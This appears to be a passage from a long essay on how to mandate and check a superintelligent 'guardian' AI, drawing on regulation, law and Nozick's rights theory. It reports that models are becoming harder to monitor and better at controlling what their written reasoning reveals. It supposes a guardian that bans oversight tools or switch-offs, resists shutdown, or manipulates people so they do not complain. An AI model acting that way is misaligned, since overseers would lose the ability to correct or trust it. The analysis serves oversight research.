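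Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of the cases. The 93 per cent error rate often given in news reports comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). All these figures are shares of the people accused, not of everyone who claimed benefits. They correspond to the share of people on the guardian's list of plotters who are innocent, which is 99 per cent.

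The investigators seem to have helped, but the table doesn't prove it, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of case. Even with an investigator, the agency got nearly half of the findings wrong. Adding a human to the process is a weak safeguard if the human mostly accepts the machine's findings.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS had often detected a real discrepancy but wrongly classified it as fraud. A guardian looking for bioterrorists would face the same difficulty, because intent is often the main difference between a terrorist and a careless scientist.

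The errors were expensive and slow to undo. The agency told one claimant, Grant Bauserman, that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it declared its own findings void and returned the money. Others lost their homes or went bankrupt, Carr reports, and a refund doesn't undo those losses. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that the victims could claim damages. Citing Hohfeld, the court reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a hope or a wish. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

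Australia made a similar mistake with Robodebt, a welfare scheme that averaged people's incomes over fortnights and billed them for debts they didn't owe. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. A commission of inquiry found evidence that senior officials who designed and ran the scheme had known it was unlawful.

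A superintelligence would presumably not repeat MiDAS's error of assuming that people earn the same amount every week, so the case is more relevant as evidence of how errors come to light and who corrects them. Lawyers, journalists, auditors and a congressman put pressure on the agency, and courts could order it to pay. A guardian would need critics who could do the same, but it could outargue them and perhaps ignore them.

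### Checking whether people obey

Compliance checking is how the guardian finds out whether people obey a rule, and mandate checking is how people find out whether the guardian stays within its powers. For a given rule, one check can be easy and the other almost impossible.

The best-known evidence on compliance checking comes from oil tankers. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) explains that after a delivery, tankers used to wash out their cargo tanks with seawater or fill them with it as ballast. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, stuck to the inside of the tanks, and captains pumped the oily water overboard. This put a million tons or more of oil into the sea every year.

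The international treaty MARPOL addressed the problem with two sets of rules. The first limited discharges. Near coasts, a tanker could leave no visible trace of oil. Further out, it could discharge no more than 60 litres per mile and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. The second set required machinery for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, and separate tanks for ballast water. Tankers built after 1982 needed both types of equipment.

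Mitchell found that tankers complied far more with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, although owners had a financial reason to do the opposite. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the oil was enough to meet the discharge limits and could save $17,000 a voyage. The oil companies supported the limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rules.

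The explanation is mostly how easy the rules were to check and enforce. An inspector in any port, or anyone who watched the ship being built, could see whether it had the right tanks. The port could then detain the ship until it no longer threatened the sea, which was expensive for the owner. A government enforcing the limit of 60 litres per mile had to catch the ship at sea using aircraft or naval patrols, and then leave the prosecution to the country where the ship was registered. The captain could also break the limit on any voyage, whereas the owner decided on the equipment only once.

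The limit of 1/15,000 looks like an exception, because it had a simple test. A tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil on the way. But the test was of little use, because the inspectors who could apply it worked in the ports of oil-exporting countries, which had little obvious reason to prosecute their own customers.

Carrigan and Harrington describe a similar contrast between two Dutch taxes on water pollution. A tax on industrial discharges helped cut them by more than 90 per cent, while a tax on farm manure achieved very little. There were fewer factories than farms, and factory waste was easier to measure. The industrial tax also had a more effective regulator, so measurement wasn't the only difference.

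For a guardian, the equivalent of a ballast tank might be a large data centre or a machine that makes DNA. These are relatively few and hard to hide, and an inspector can examine them before anything goes wrong. Rules about outcomes are much less useful against catastrophes. Carrigan and Harrington describe how New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with general performance standards, after which builders tried cheaper materials that nobody had tested for long-term water resistance. By the time anyone knew the standard had failed, thousands of homes were at risk of collapse. Under a rule that only forbids causing a pandemic, a violation could likewise be discovered too late to prevent the harm.

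But rules about equipment are also broader. The treaty made every owner buy the tanks, including those whose captains would have handled the oil carefully without them. A guardian that regulates DNA machines will likewise burden thousands of harmless laboratories. A superintelligent guardian might escape this trade-off by watching every experiment closely and punishing only the people who run dangerous ones. Fewer harmless experiments would then be caught, but everyone would be under surveillance, and the guardian's judgements would be much harder for anyone else to check.

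### Checking the guardian

Nobody has tried to check the mandate of a superintelligence, so the nearest evidence concerns existing AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before their release, published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in May 2026. The report divides oversight of an AI system into three stages: auditing it before people use it, monitoring it while it works, and investigating after something has gone wrong.

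Monitoring usually means having a second AI model review the first one's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. A system is monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch undesirable behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to.

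These findings concern today's models, and researchers may develop better methods, so they don't show that a guardian would be impossible to check. But the trend is in the wrong direction, and a guardian would be far more capable than any model the institute tested. The night watchman proposal assumes that people have already solved alignment, but they would still need some way of knowing that they had, and auditing and monitoring are among the main ways of finding out.

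Some kinds of overreach would be especially hard to detect. If a guardian blocks an experiment because it might start a plague, nobody learns whether the experiment would have been harmless. The guardian's probability estimates would be about as hard to test. To be 95 per cent confident that a certain kind of experiment causes a catastrophe less than once in a million times, people would need to observe about 3 million of them without a catastrophe. Regulators can often start with a rough guess and correct it by trial and error, but Carrigan and Harrington point out that this may be infeasible when an error could be catastrophic. People would have to judge the guardian by its reasoning, the kind of evidence the institute thinks is getting weaker.

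The choice of rule can make it easier to check whether a guardian has stayed within its mandate. Suppose a guardian may close only those data centres that use more than a stated amount of electricity. If it closes a smaller one, the owner can use an electricity bill to prove that the guardian exceeded its powers. If the guardian may instead close any data centre that might produce a dangerous AI system, the owner has nothing to measure and can only dispute the guardian's opinion.

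## Bans

Governments leave much dangerous conduct alone until it hurts somebody. A builder who drops a hammer from a crane, for example, pays damages only if it causes harm and the victim sues. A ban applies before any harm occurs, so it also restricts people who would have caused none. Anyone who wants a guardian to enforce bans has to explain why waiting for harm would be worse.

### Acting before the harm

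The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between waiting and acting early depends on whether the authority or the person creating the risk knows more about it, whether that person could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act isn't worth doing. But if people pay only when harm occurs, liability deters only those with assets of at least 500, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss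 of 50. A fine that is sure to be imposed for the act itself would deter anyone with assets of at least 50.

If an act brings a benefit *b* and causes harm with probability *p*, liability deters only people whose assets are at least *b*/*p*. Suppose an experiment is worth $10,000 to a laboratory and has a one in a million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but liability would deter the laboratory only if it had at least $10 billion to lose. If the catastrophe is extinction, liability wouldn't deter even a laboratory with that much, because nobody would be left to sue.

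A fine for the experiment would deter an ordinary laboratory if inspectors usually caught violations, but it would not deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who don't expect to need their money. When penalties are too weak, Shavell's remaining option is to prevent the act physically, as a water company does when it fences off a reservoir because polluters are hard to catch.

This is a strong case for stopping a plague weapon before anyone uses it. Shavell's other two considerations, what the state knows and what enforcement costs, usually restrain governments. A state that cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody may do better to punish those who brandish a gun than to stop everyone from carrying one. It could also prevent bad driving by seating a police officer beside every driver, but Shavell calls this "absurdly expensive". A superintelligent guardian might know more about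 an experiment than the scientists running it, and putting a copy of it in every car might cost very little. Both reasons for restraint would then be weaker, and the same analysis would support early intervention in bad driving as well as in plagues. Shavell measures welfare as the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm done and the costs of enforcement, and does not separately count how unpleasant it would be to have the police officer in the car.

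Shavell notes that a state that knows more than its citizens could take the gentler option of telling them what it knows. That helps a farmer who doesn't know that an insecticide causes cancer, but it doesn't protect the public from somebody who wants to spread poison. Early intervention also need not replace lawsuits. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally best, so victims of a survivable leak could still sue a laboratory that had obeyed every ban.

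### Why not charge for the risk?

A guardian could in principle tax dangerous experiments instead of forbidding them. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic comparison of the two methods. Suppose a government wants factories to pollute less. It can order them to meet a pollution limit, or it can set a price on pollution and let them decide how much to cut. If the government knows all the costs and benefits, both methods give the same result. If it is unsure of the factories' costs, an order fixes the amount of pollution but may be very expensive to meet, while a price limits the expense but may leave the air dirty.

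Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / 2(*C*″)².

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of making the air a little cleaner, and *C*″ is how quickly that cost rises as the air gets cleaner. *B*″ is negative because each further improvement is worth less than the one before. A large negative value means that the benefit of more cleaning falls sharply beyond the target and the damage rises sharply short of it. Prices are better when Δ is positive. If σ² = 4 and *C*″ = 1, setting *B*″ to −0.1 gives Δ = 1.8, which favours prices, and setting it to −10 gives Δ = −18, which favours quantities by ten times as much.

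Weitzman illustrates the steep case with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price might attract too few planes, which would be a disaster. Climate change is often the opposite case. *Climate Change Catastrophes*, by Pizer, explains the usual argument for a carbon price, which is that each extra ton of emissions does about as much damage as the last. Engineered plagues resemble the rescue, since a single release might kill nearly everyone. A tax on releases would still allow them by anyone willing to pay.

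Weitzman's formula can't extend the argument to extinction, because he derived it for small uncertainties about costs, near the best level of output. It also assumes that the government can put probabilities on the possible cost and benefit curves. Hill (2024) points out in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* that climate science typically doesn't supply such probabilities. Nobody has reliable ones for engineered plagues either. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* also objects that Weitzman's result depends on a fixed tax rate. A tax that rose in step with the harm would beat a quantity limit. For extinction, however, that tax would exceed anyone's wealth, so it would work as a ban for anyone who cares about money.

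A quantity limit can also be set above zero. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may still keep smallpox virus for research. A complete ban makes sense when even one unit is intolerable, which is true of releasing smallpox but not obviously of storing it.

### Rules, standards and a speed limit

"Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit conduct that happens often, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

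Attempts to destroy civilisation are rare and varied, which suggests a standard, such as a ban on creating a serious risk of a pandemic. But a court can't wait until after an extinction to decide which risks were serious, so the guardian would have to apply the standard in advance. In practice, the ban would cover whatever the guardian predicted to be dangerous.

A precise rule limits that discretion, but it prohibits some harmless acts and permits some dangerous ones. Suppose a treaty bans possession of 20 listed viruses. It would stop a vaccine maker who needs one of them but allow a terrorist to modify a related virus that isn't listed. Extending the list to every related virus would prohibit the terrorist's work, but it would also stop many more vaccine makers.

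Even a precise rule leaves more to interpretation than one might expect. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of a speed limit. Speeding is a good test because the driver's reasons don't affect liability, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains. The programmers were computer science students and the limit was 55 miles an hour, according to Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023). They all worked from the same sensor record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they had two weeks, and one group had to enforce the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third worked from a prepared specification.

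The programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drive. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later reported in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that the experiment showed a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any day. Part of the difficulty was deciding how to count offences. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver speeds for ten minutes, the driver has committed either 600 offences or one, and a speed limit of 55 doesn't specify which. The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, as police officers usually do. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

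A superintelligence would write better code than students with a two-week deadline, but the main problem was that the text of the law left questions open, so somebody had to answer them. The researchers concluded that this should be someone with authority to make rules, and that the code should be open to examination. A ban on invasions is much less precise than a speed limit, and a guardian that supplied the missing details itself would be making law.

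### Making the act impossible

So far the offender has been able to break the ban and be punished later. Yudkowsky's Sysop would remove that choice, because a weapon aimed at a neighbour would not work. Several legal scholars have considered milder versions. Edward Cheng has argued that governments often control everyday offences better by changing people's surroundings than by threatening penalties. Michael Rich has examined cars that will not start if the driver is drunk.

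Such a car has several advantages. It stops drivers who are too drunk to think about prison. It treats rich and poor drivers alike, nobody gets a criminal record, and a driver it stops by mistake can call a taxi. Carrigan and Harrington distinguish "absolute deterrence", which aims to prevent every violation, from "optimal deterrence", which aims to prevent only the inefficient ones. Physical prevention is a way to achieve absolute deterrence, which few people want for speeding.

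Breaking the law is sometimes right. Courts recognise a defence of necessity for people who break a law to avoid a greater harm, such as a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. Hartzog and colleagues also mention a person under a restraining order who can get home only by a bridge inside the forbidden area. A judge can excuse these people afterwards, but cannot help them if a locked car or a closed bridge stopped them from acting. Hartzog therefore considers perfect prevention even more troubling than perfect enforcement. The legal philosopher Roger Brownsword worries that people who cannot do wrong lose the chance to do right for moral reasons, and Timo Rademacher asks whether people need a right to violate the law. Disobedience also helps to change bad laws, since a person who breaks one openly can challenge it in court and embarrass the government that defends it.

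These arguments are weak when the act is mass killing. It is hard to imagine how releasing a plague could avert a greater harm, and no reform movement needs the freedom to commit genocide. The would-be killer's moral character, which concerns Brownsword, matters less than the lives of the victims, who would lose every chance to act morally. Preventing the killing itself, by force if necessary, seems clearly right if the guardian is correct about the facts.

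But a guardian would often have to intervene earlier, when someone buys a machine or grows a virus, and at that stage there is again a case for allowing disobedience. During an outbreak, a doctor might need to grow a banned virus to test a treatment. If the ban carries a prison sentence, the doctor can take the risk and plead necessity, but if the guardian has disabled the equipment, the patients die. Intervening closer to the killing would reduce the number of such cases but leave the guardian less time to correct a failure.

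Hartzog and colleagues suggest that whoever automates one part of law enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement, and some inefficiency, in another. For example, if machines detect offences, people should review what they flag. At the conference where Shay's group presented the experiment, another speaker discussed systems that automatically remove videos for alleged copyright infringement, and argued that appealing should be as easy as getting a video removed. A guardian could apply this to equipment bans by giving the doctor an immediate hearing, but it could hardly do so for somebody holding an open vial of plague in an airport.

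### Two weapons treaties

Two treaties already ban weapons of mass killing, but they differ greatly in how compliance is checked. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections, arguing that these would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

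The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit them. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used chlorine and sarin after the country joined.

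Inspections explain only part of the difference. An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons, whereas a biological weapon can be grown from a single vial, in the same equipment that makes vaccines. A guardian that watched closely enough to tell weapons work from vaccine production would also see the secrets that the United States wanted to keep from inspectors.

Both treaties ban weapons by purpose, which is a standard. The chemical treaty also lists particular chemicals, mainly to determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may visit. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 wasn't listed, but the ban already covered it because of its purpose. A guardian could similarly combine a broad ban on the weapons with a short list of places it may enter.

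The chemical treaty also has some checks to keep inspectors within their mandate. A member may demand a short-notice inspection of another country, but the treaty's executive council can, by a three-quarters vote, stop one it considers abusive. The inspected country can also cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. These safeguards work because the inspectors depend on governments for money and access. A guardian that could see through the covers, or finance itself, would obey the vote only if its designers had successfully trained it to.

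### Invasions and inventions

The night watchman's ban on invasion is about as narrow as a guardian's ban could be, because few invasions are harmless. It would still have blocked Vietnam's 1978 invasion of Cambodia, which removed the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. Under the proposal, the night watchman would stop such a genocide itself, so a ban on rescue invasions is acceptable only if the night watchman can be relied on to do that.

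The guardian would more often misjudge intentions, since an army preparing to invade can look like one on exercise. The proposal's warning helps, because a country that planned only an exercise can call it off and lose little. If the guardian destroys the weapons anyway, the country could need years to replace them. The word "invasion" could also come to cover blockades, cyberattacks or the arming of rebels, so a treaty would have to explicitly include or exclude them.

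Compliance is easy to check because armies are large and move slowly. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* expects invasions to be easy to observe and bioterrorism to be "a little trickier". The mandate is also easier to check than most. If the night watchman destroyed tanks that it said were about to enter Poland, other governments could look at satellite photographs of where the tanks had been. The post also proposes that the major powers agree on a written list of the ASI's duties and verify that its training followed the list and gave it no hidden loyalties. It considers it reasonable to hope for a process about half as trustworthy as this. If the United States and China couldn't trust one system, each might build its own and have it watch the other side.

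Goertzel's AI Nanny must prevent technologies "that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals". This ban applies even if a technology poses no risk of catastrophe, so it could cover many that are harmless or useful. The nanny relies on worldwide surveillance, so strong encryption might threaten its goals, as might a drug that made people much more intelligent or a cheap way to disable robots. Hartzog and colleagues value some means of evading surveillance because these keep automated enforcement imperfect, and the nanny could forbid them for the same reason.

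The ban also conflicts with the nanny's planned handover to a more intelligent successor after 200 years, since somebody has to develop that successor first. If people were ready to build it in year 150, the nanny might reasonably see it as a threat to its remaining 50 years of work. Goertzel doesn't say whether the ban or the handover should take priority.

The night watchman would also have a ban to protect itself, since it would stop anyone from building an unaligned ASI of comparable power. A ban of this kind covers only what could interfere with the guardian's work. The night watchman's ban would therefore be narrower than the nanny's, because few inventions could stop a very capable system from defeating an invasion, while many might interfere with the nanny's wider work.

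Checking compliance with the nanny's ban would require watching research everywhere, because a threatening idea could come from any field. Goertzel is confident that the nanny would recognise a dangerous invention, and compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison also suggests that people would struggle to check whether the nanny was keeping to its mandate, since the chimps can't tell whether the supervisor has taken away a weapon or a toy. To oversee the nanny better, people would need tools for reading its reasoning, a second AI able to evaluate its decisions, or a reliable way to switch it off. Any of these could threaten its ability to carry out its goals, so it could ban them while following its instructions exactly. A drafter could exempt such tools by name, but only those that somebody had thought of before the nanny took charge.

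## Protection of individual rights

A right to life forbids the same killings as a ban on murder, but it also has a holder, who can complain when somebody violates it. A guardian that protects rights has to enforce people's claims against one another and respect their claims against itself. These duties conflict when the guardian could stop a massacre only by harming somebody who had no part in it.

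### One killing to prevent five

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, killing and burning its way through part of a town. An official could calm the mob by punishing someone the official knows is innocent. If the official's goal is to minimize the total number of rights violations, the official should punish the innocent person. Nozick calls this view a "utilitarianism of rights" because it treats violations the way a utilitarian treats unhappiness, as a total to minimize. He preferred to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights.

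Suppose a gang will kill five hostages unless the guardian kills a journalist who exposed its crimes, and the guardian has only two options:

| Option | Killings by the guardian | Killings by the gang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the journalist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A guardian that minimises rights violations kills the journalist because doing so leads to fewer violations in total. A guardian with a side constraint rules out any option in which it kills an innocent person, so it refuses, then does whatever else it can for the hostages.

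It may seem odd to object so strongly to killing and still let five people die instead of one. Nozick replies that there are only separate people. No one loses one life and gains five, and the journalist gets nothing in return for dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* finds this suggestive but not compelling. A utilitarian can hold that it is rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers it, without believing that society is a kind of giant person.

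A more practical argument against a minimising guardian is that it lets the gang choose the victim. Anyone who could credibly threaten five murders could make the guardian commit one. A far-sighted guardian might refuse to discourage other gangs, but then the journalist's safety would depend on the guardian's forecast of how gangs will behave.

A superintelligence would often find a third option, such as freeing the hostages, so it might face this kind of dilemma less often than a human official. But it would also notice opportunities that no official could. A minimising guardian would have a reason to lock up a particular teenager today if it predicted that doing so would prevent five murders over the next 30 years.

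An engineer might try to compromise by making the guardian count each killing of its own as *k* killings by other people. It would then minimise

*kV*<sub>G</sub> + *V*<sub>O</sub>,

where *V*<sub>G</sub> is the number of people it kills and *V*<sub>O</sub> is the number other people kill. It spares the journalist if *k* is more than 5. Setting *k* at 1,000 sounds very safe, but suppose there is a one in a million chance that a terrorist will kill all 8 billion people. The expected number of killings is 8,000, so the guardian would kill seven innocent people to remove the risk.

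Nozick considered giving the agent's own violations infinite weight, so that nothing could outweigh them, but dismissed this as a gimmick for turning a constraint into a goal. It would also work badly in a guardian that calculates expected values, because even a tiny chance of killing an innocent person would outweigh everything else. The guardian couldn't disable a tank, for example, if doing so carried any such risk. A usable constraint has to specify how much risk to innocent people counts as a violation.

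Aggressors could exploit a strict constraint too. Nozick imagines innocent people strapped to the fronts of tanks, so that nobody can hit the tanks without hitting the people. He leaves open whether a defender may fire. The night watchman is supposed to destroy an invader's weapons without injuring anyone, so an army that used such shields might be able to keep advancing.

Compensation could soften the constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick at one point allows some violations without consent, provided that the victim receives enough to be no worse off. A guardian could compensate a vaccine researcher it had mistakenly suspected and delayed for a day, but not someone it had killed. However, a very rich guardian could afford many violations, and Nozick says elsewhere that such a system uses people as means. He also notes that a rule against sacrificing one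 person for others doesn't forbid using force on someone for their own good. A guardian bound only by that rule could confine a mountaineer to keep him safe.

In a footnote, Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The designers of a guardian can't avoid it, because preventing catastrophes is the guardian's purpose. Yudkowsky gave one answer in his 2001 message about the Sysop. If the scheme broke down badly enough, people could leave without a Sysop, and torture and child abuse might return, but he accepted this because the alternative was extinction. An exception for extinction is hard to reject in principle, but the guardian itself would estimate the risk of extinction, so people would need to trust its estimates before they could rely on the constraint.

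### When police must protect a life

A guardian might obey every side constraint and still do nothing for the hostages. Nozick thought that having a right doesn't by itself entitle anyone to have that right protected. The entitlement has to come from something else, such as a contract. People who built a guardian would presumably want it to have a duty to protect them, and European human rights law has a well-developed example of such a duty.

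The leading case began at a London school in 1987, when a teacher named Paget-Lewis became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He stalked the boy, gave him presents and took his surname. Somebody stole school files, and vandals repeatedly attacked the family's home. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet, who survived, and killed his father, Ali.

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), held that a state fails in its duty to protect life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes, and failed to take steps within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk. The British government argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, but the court rejected this as too rigid.

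The court still found no violation. A psychiatrist had seen Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, and nothing firmly linked him to the vandalism. He had reportedly threatened to "do a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a mass shooting in 1987, but the court thought he probably had the deputy headmaster in mind. The police could have searched his home or tried to have him detained, but the court wasn't persuaded that this would have prevented the shooting.

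The judges limited the duty because human behaviour is unpredictable, police resources are limited, and officers must respect suspects' privacy and legal rights. English courts apply a demanding standard, and Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes a senior judge who called the necessary degree of risk "very high". Briggs (2022), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?*, complains that judges call the right to life fundamental but interpret the duty so narrowly that they undermine that right.

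A superintelligent guardian would remove several of these limits. If it watched everyone, it would know about nearly every plan to kill. An English court ruled that a victim of the Yorkshire Ripper was at no special risk merely because she was young and female, but a guardian could identify a serial killer's or burglar's next victim. A judge in that case worried that a policeman who concentrated on one crime might be accused of neglecting others. A guardian that could run many copies of itself would have less need to choose which crimes to concentrate on.

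The requirement that the risk be immediate would also become harder to justify. If a guardian could reliably predict a murder a year ahead, the main reason to wait would be that the would-be killer might change his mind. That is a good reason not to imprison him, but a weak reason to leave the victim unprotected. The guardian could guard the Osmans' house or stop Paget-Lewis from getting a gun without treating him as a murderer.

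Ignorance and scarce resources no longer restrain the guardian, which leaves only the suspect's rights and the legal limits on its powers. Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, observes that human rights are meant to restrain the state but may also require it to intervene more. She treats the state's knowledge of a risk as central to when it must act. If a guardian "ought to have known" whatever it could have found out, its duty to protect would become a reason to watch everybody. Its mandate would therefore have to specify what it may look at, as well as whom it must protect.

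### Three additions to the mandate

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes leaving one-off murders to national governments. This makes sense if the guardian's only duties are the ones in the treaty, but a guardian that minimised rights violations would have no reason to limit itself to preventing genocide. Murderers kill more than 400,000 people in a typical year, more than most wars do. Suppose the guardian is looking for bioterrorists and learns that a man is about to poison his wife. Keeping quiet would be hard to defend to her family, and tipping off the police would take almost no effort. But if it passed on every such tip, surveillance meant to prevent plagues would also be used to police ordinary crime.

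A reader of the post suggested that an AI investigator could search widely for self-replicating weapons, report only on those, and then erase everything else it had learned. This would protect privacy better than a human investigator could, since people can't forget on command. The AI would also have to erase what it knew about the planned poisoning. Another reader replied that nobody would trust a promise to search only for bioweapons, and that even an honest search would set a tempting precedent. The temptation would be strong, because the first extension of the mandate, to cover the poisoning, would save somebody's life.

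The second addition would protect countries from extortion in negotiations. The post's example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless some Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing the pictures would not violate any of the rights that Nozick's minimal state protects, so the night watchman would have to enforce a new right of governments not to be pressured in certain ways. One commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does.

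A possible test is whether the country would have any reason to carry out its threat other than to create pressure. The United States would have no other reason to draw the pictures, so its threat fails the test. A country's threat to buy its gas elsewhere unless the price falls passes, because the country would save money. But sanctions on a government that tortures prisoners often fail the test, because they hurt the country that imposes them and mainly serve to apply pressure. A guardian that enforced this test could take away one of the main peaceful ways of defending rights. It would also have to judge diplomats' motives, which might mean listening to their private discussions.

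The third addition is to prevent "entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism". It concerns citizens' claims against their own government. Nozick remarks that a principle of non-aggression fits individuals better than nations, because nations contain people whom outsiders may legitimately protect. This supports intervention, but intervening also involves the guardian in domestic politics. One reader of the post asked who could intervene against a brutally oppressive state, and what would happen if a persecuted ethnic group tried to secede.

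Deciding when to intervene makes the guardian's task harder. If it acts as soon as a government starts using AI to read its opponents' messages, it may overrule a government that voters could still remove. If it waits until citizens can no longer resist, it may have to dismantle the police and organise elections. Either way, the guardian needs a view about what makes a government legitimate, which it wouldn't need to recognise an invasion.

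The night watchman also rather resembles what it is supposed to prevent, because it is an AI that enforces rules on everyone and resists being shut down. One commenter called a global monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". The major powers could amend the night watchman's duties by consensus, but this gives each of them, including any dictatorships, a veto and gives individuals no say. People who understand freedom as non-domination, the absence of anyone able to interfere with them at will, could object even if the night watchman never misused its power.

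### Police patrols and fire alarms

A guardian could enforce some rights without watching everyone, because the people who hold those rights can complain when they are violated. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines some of what agencies do to look for misconduct. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and responds when they do. Fire alarms take Congress less effort, so a shortage of patrols doesn't prove that it has given up on oversight. In practice Congress uses both, and carries out a great deal of oversight that no complaint has prompted.

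A guardian that relied on alarms would respond to people who asked for help. This would work fairly well against extortion, because a threatened government knows about the threat, although it might also describe every hard bargain as extortion. It would work badly against engineered plagues, because nobody has a complaint while the terrorist is growing the virus, and afterwards the victims may be dead. An alarm also works only if someone takes it seriously. In the Osman case, school staff met the police five times between March and May 1987, and the police treated the problem as an internal school matter.

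People could use the same method to check the guardian's mandate. If one person in a thousand complained about the guardian each year, there would be 8 million complaints. If each official decided 200 cases a year, 40,000 officials could handle them, which the world could easily afford. The officials would need a way to obtain evidence without relying on the guardian, and the power to make it stop or pay.

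Side constraints would make these complaints much easier to judge. If a guardian may never imprison an innocent person, a prisoner only has to show that he is innocent. If it may imprison him to prevent five murders, he also has to show that the murders wouldn't have happened, and his imprisonment may have destroyed the evidence. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a dispute between scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and others who assume that oversight solves the problem. The worry about being misled is more serious with a guardian when a case depends on a prediction that only the guardian can make.

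Alarms would still miss some of the worst abuses. A dead person can't complain, and relatives may not know that the guardian was responsible. Someone the guardian had manipulated into thinking it had treated them well wouldn't complain either. Human auditors could add patrols by investigating a random sample of deaths and interviewing people who had withdrawn complaints. This might uncover secret killings, but it would be less effective against manipulation, because successfully manipulated people would sincerely tell the auditors that nothing was wrong.

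## Property regimes

Owners can sell their property, so a guardian that protects it has to know who owns what and which transfers are valid. The guardian's discretion depends partly on what the law lets people do when they want something that belongs to someone else.

### One smoky factory under three rules

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguish three ways to protect an entitlement, which is whatever the law grants one side when people's interests conflict. They imagine a factory owner, Taney, whose smoke drifts over his neighbour Marshall's land. Suppose cheap coal saves Taney $10,000 a year, the smoke does Marshall $6,000 of harm, and Marshall is entitled to clean air.

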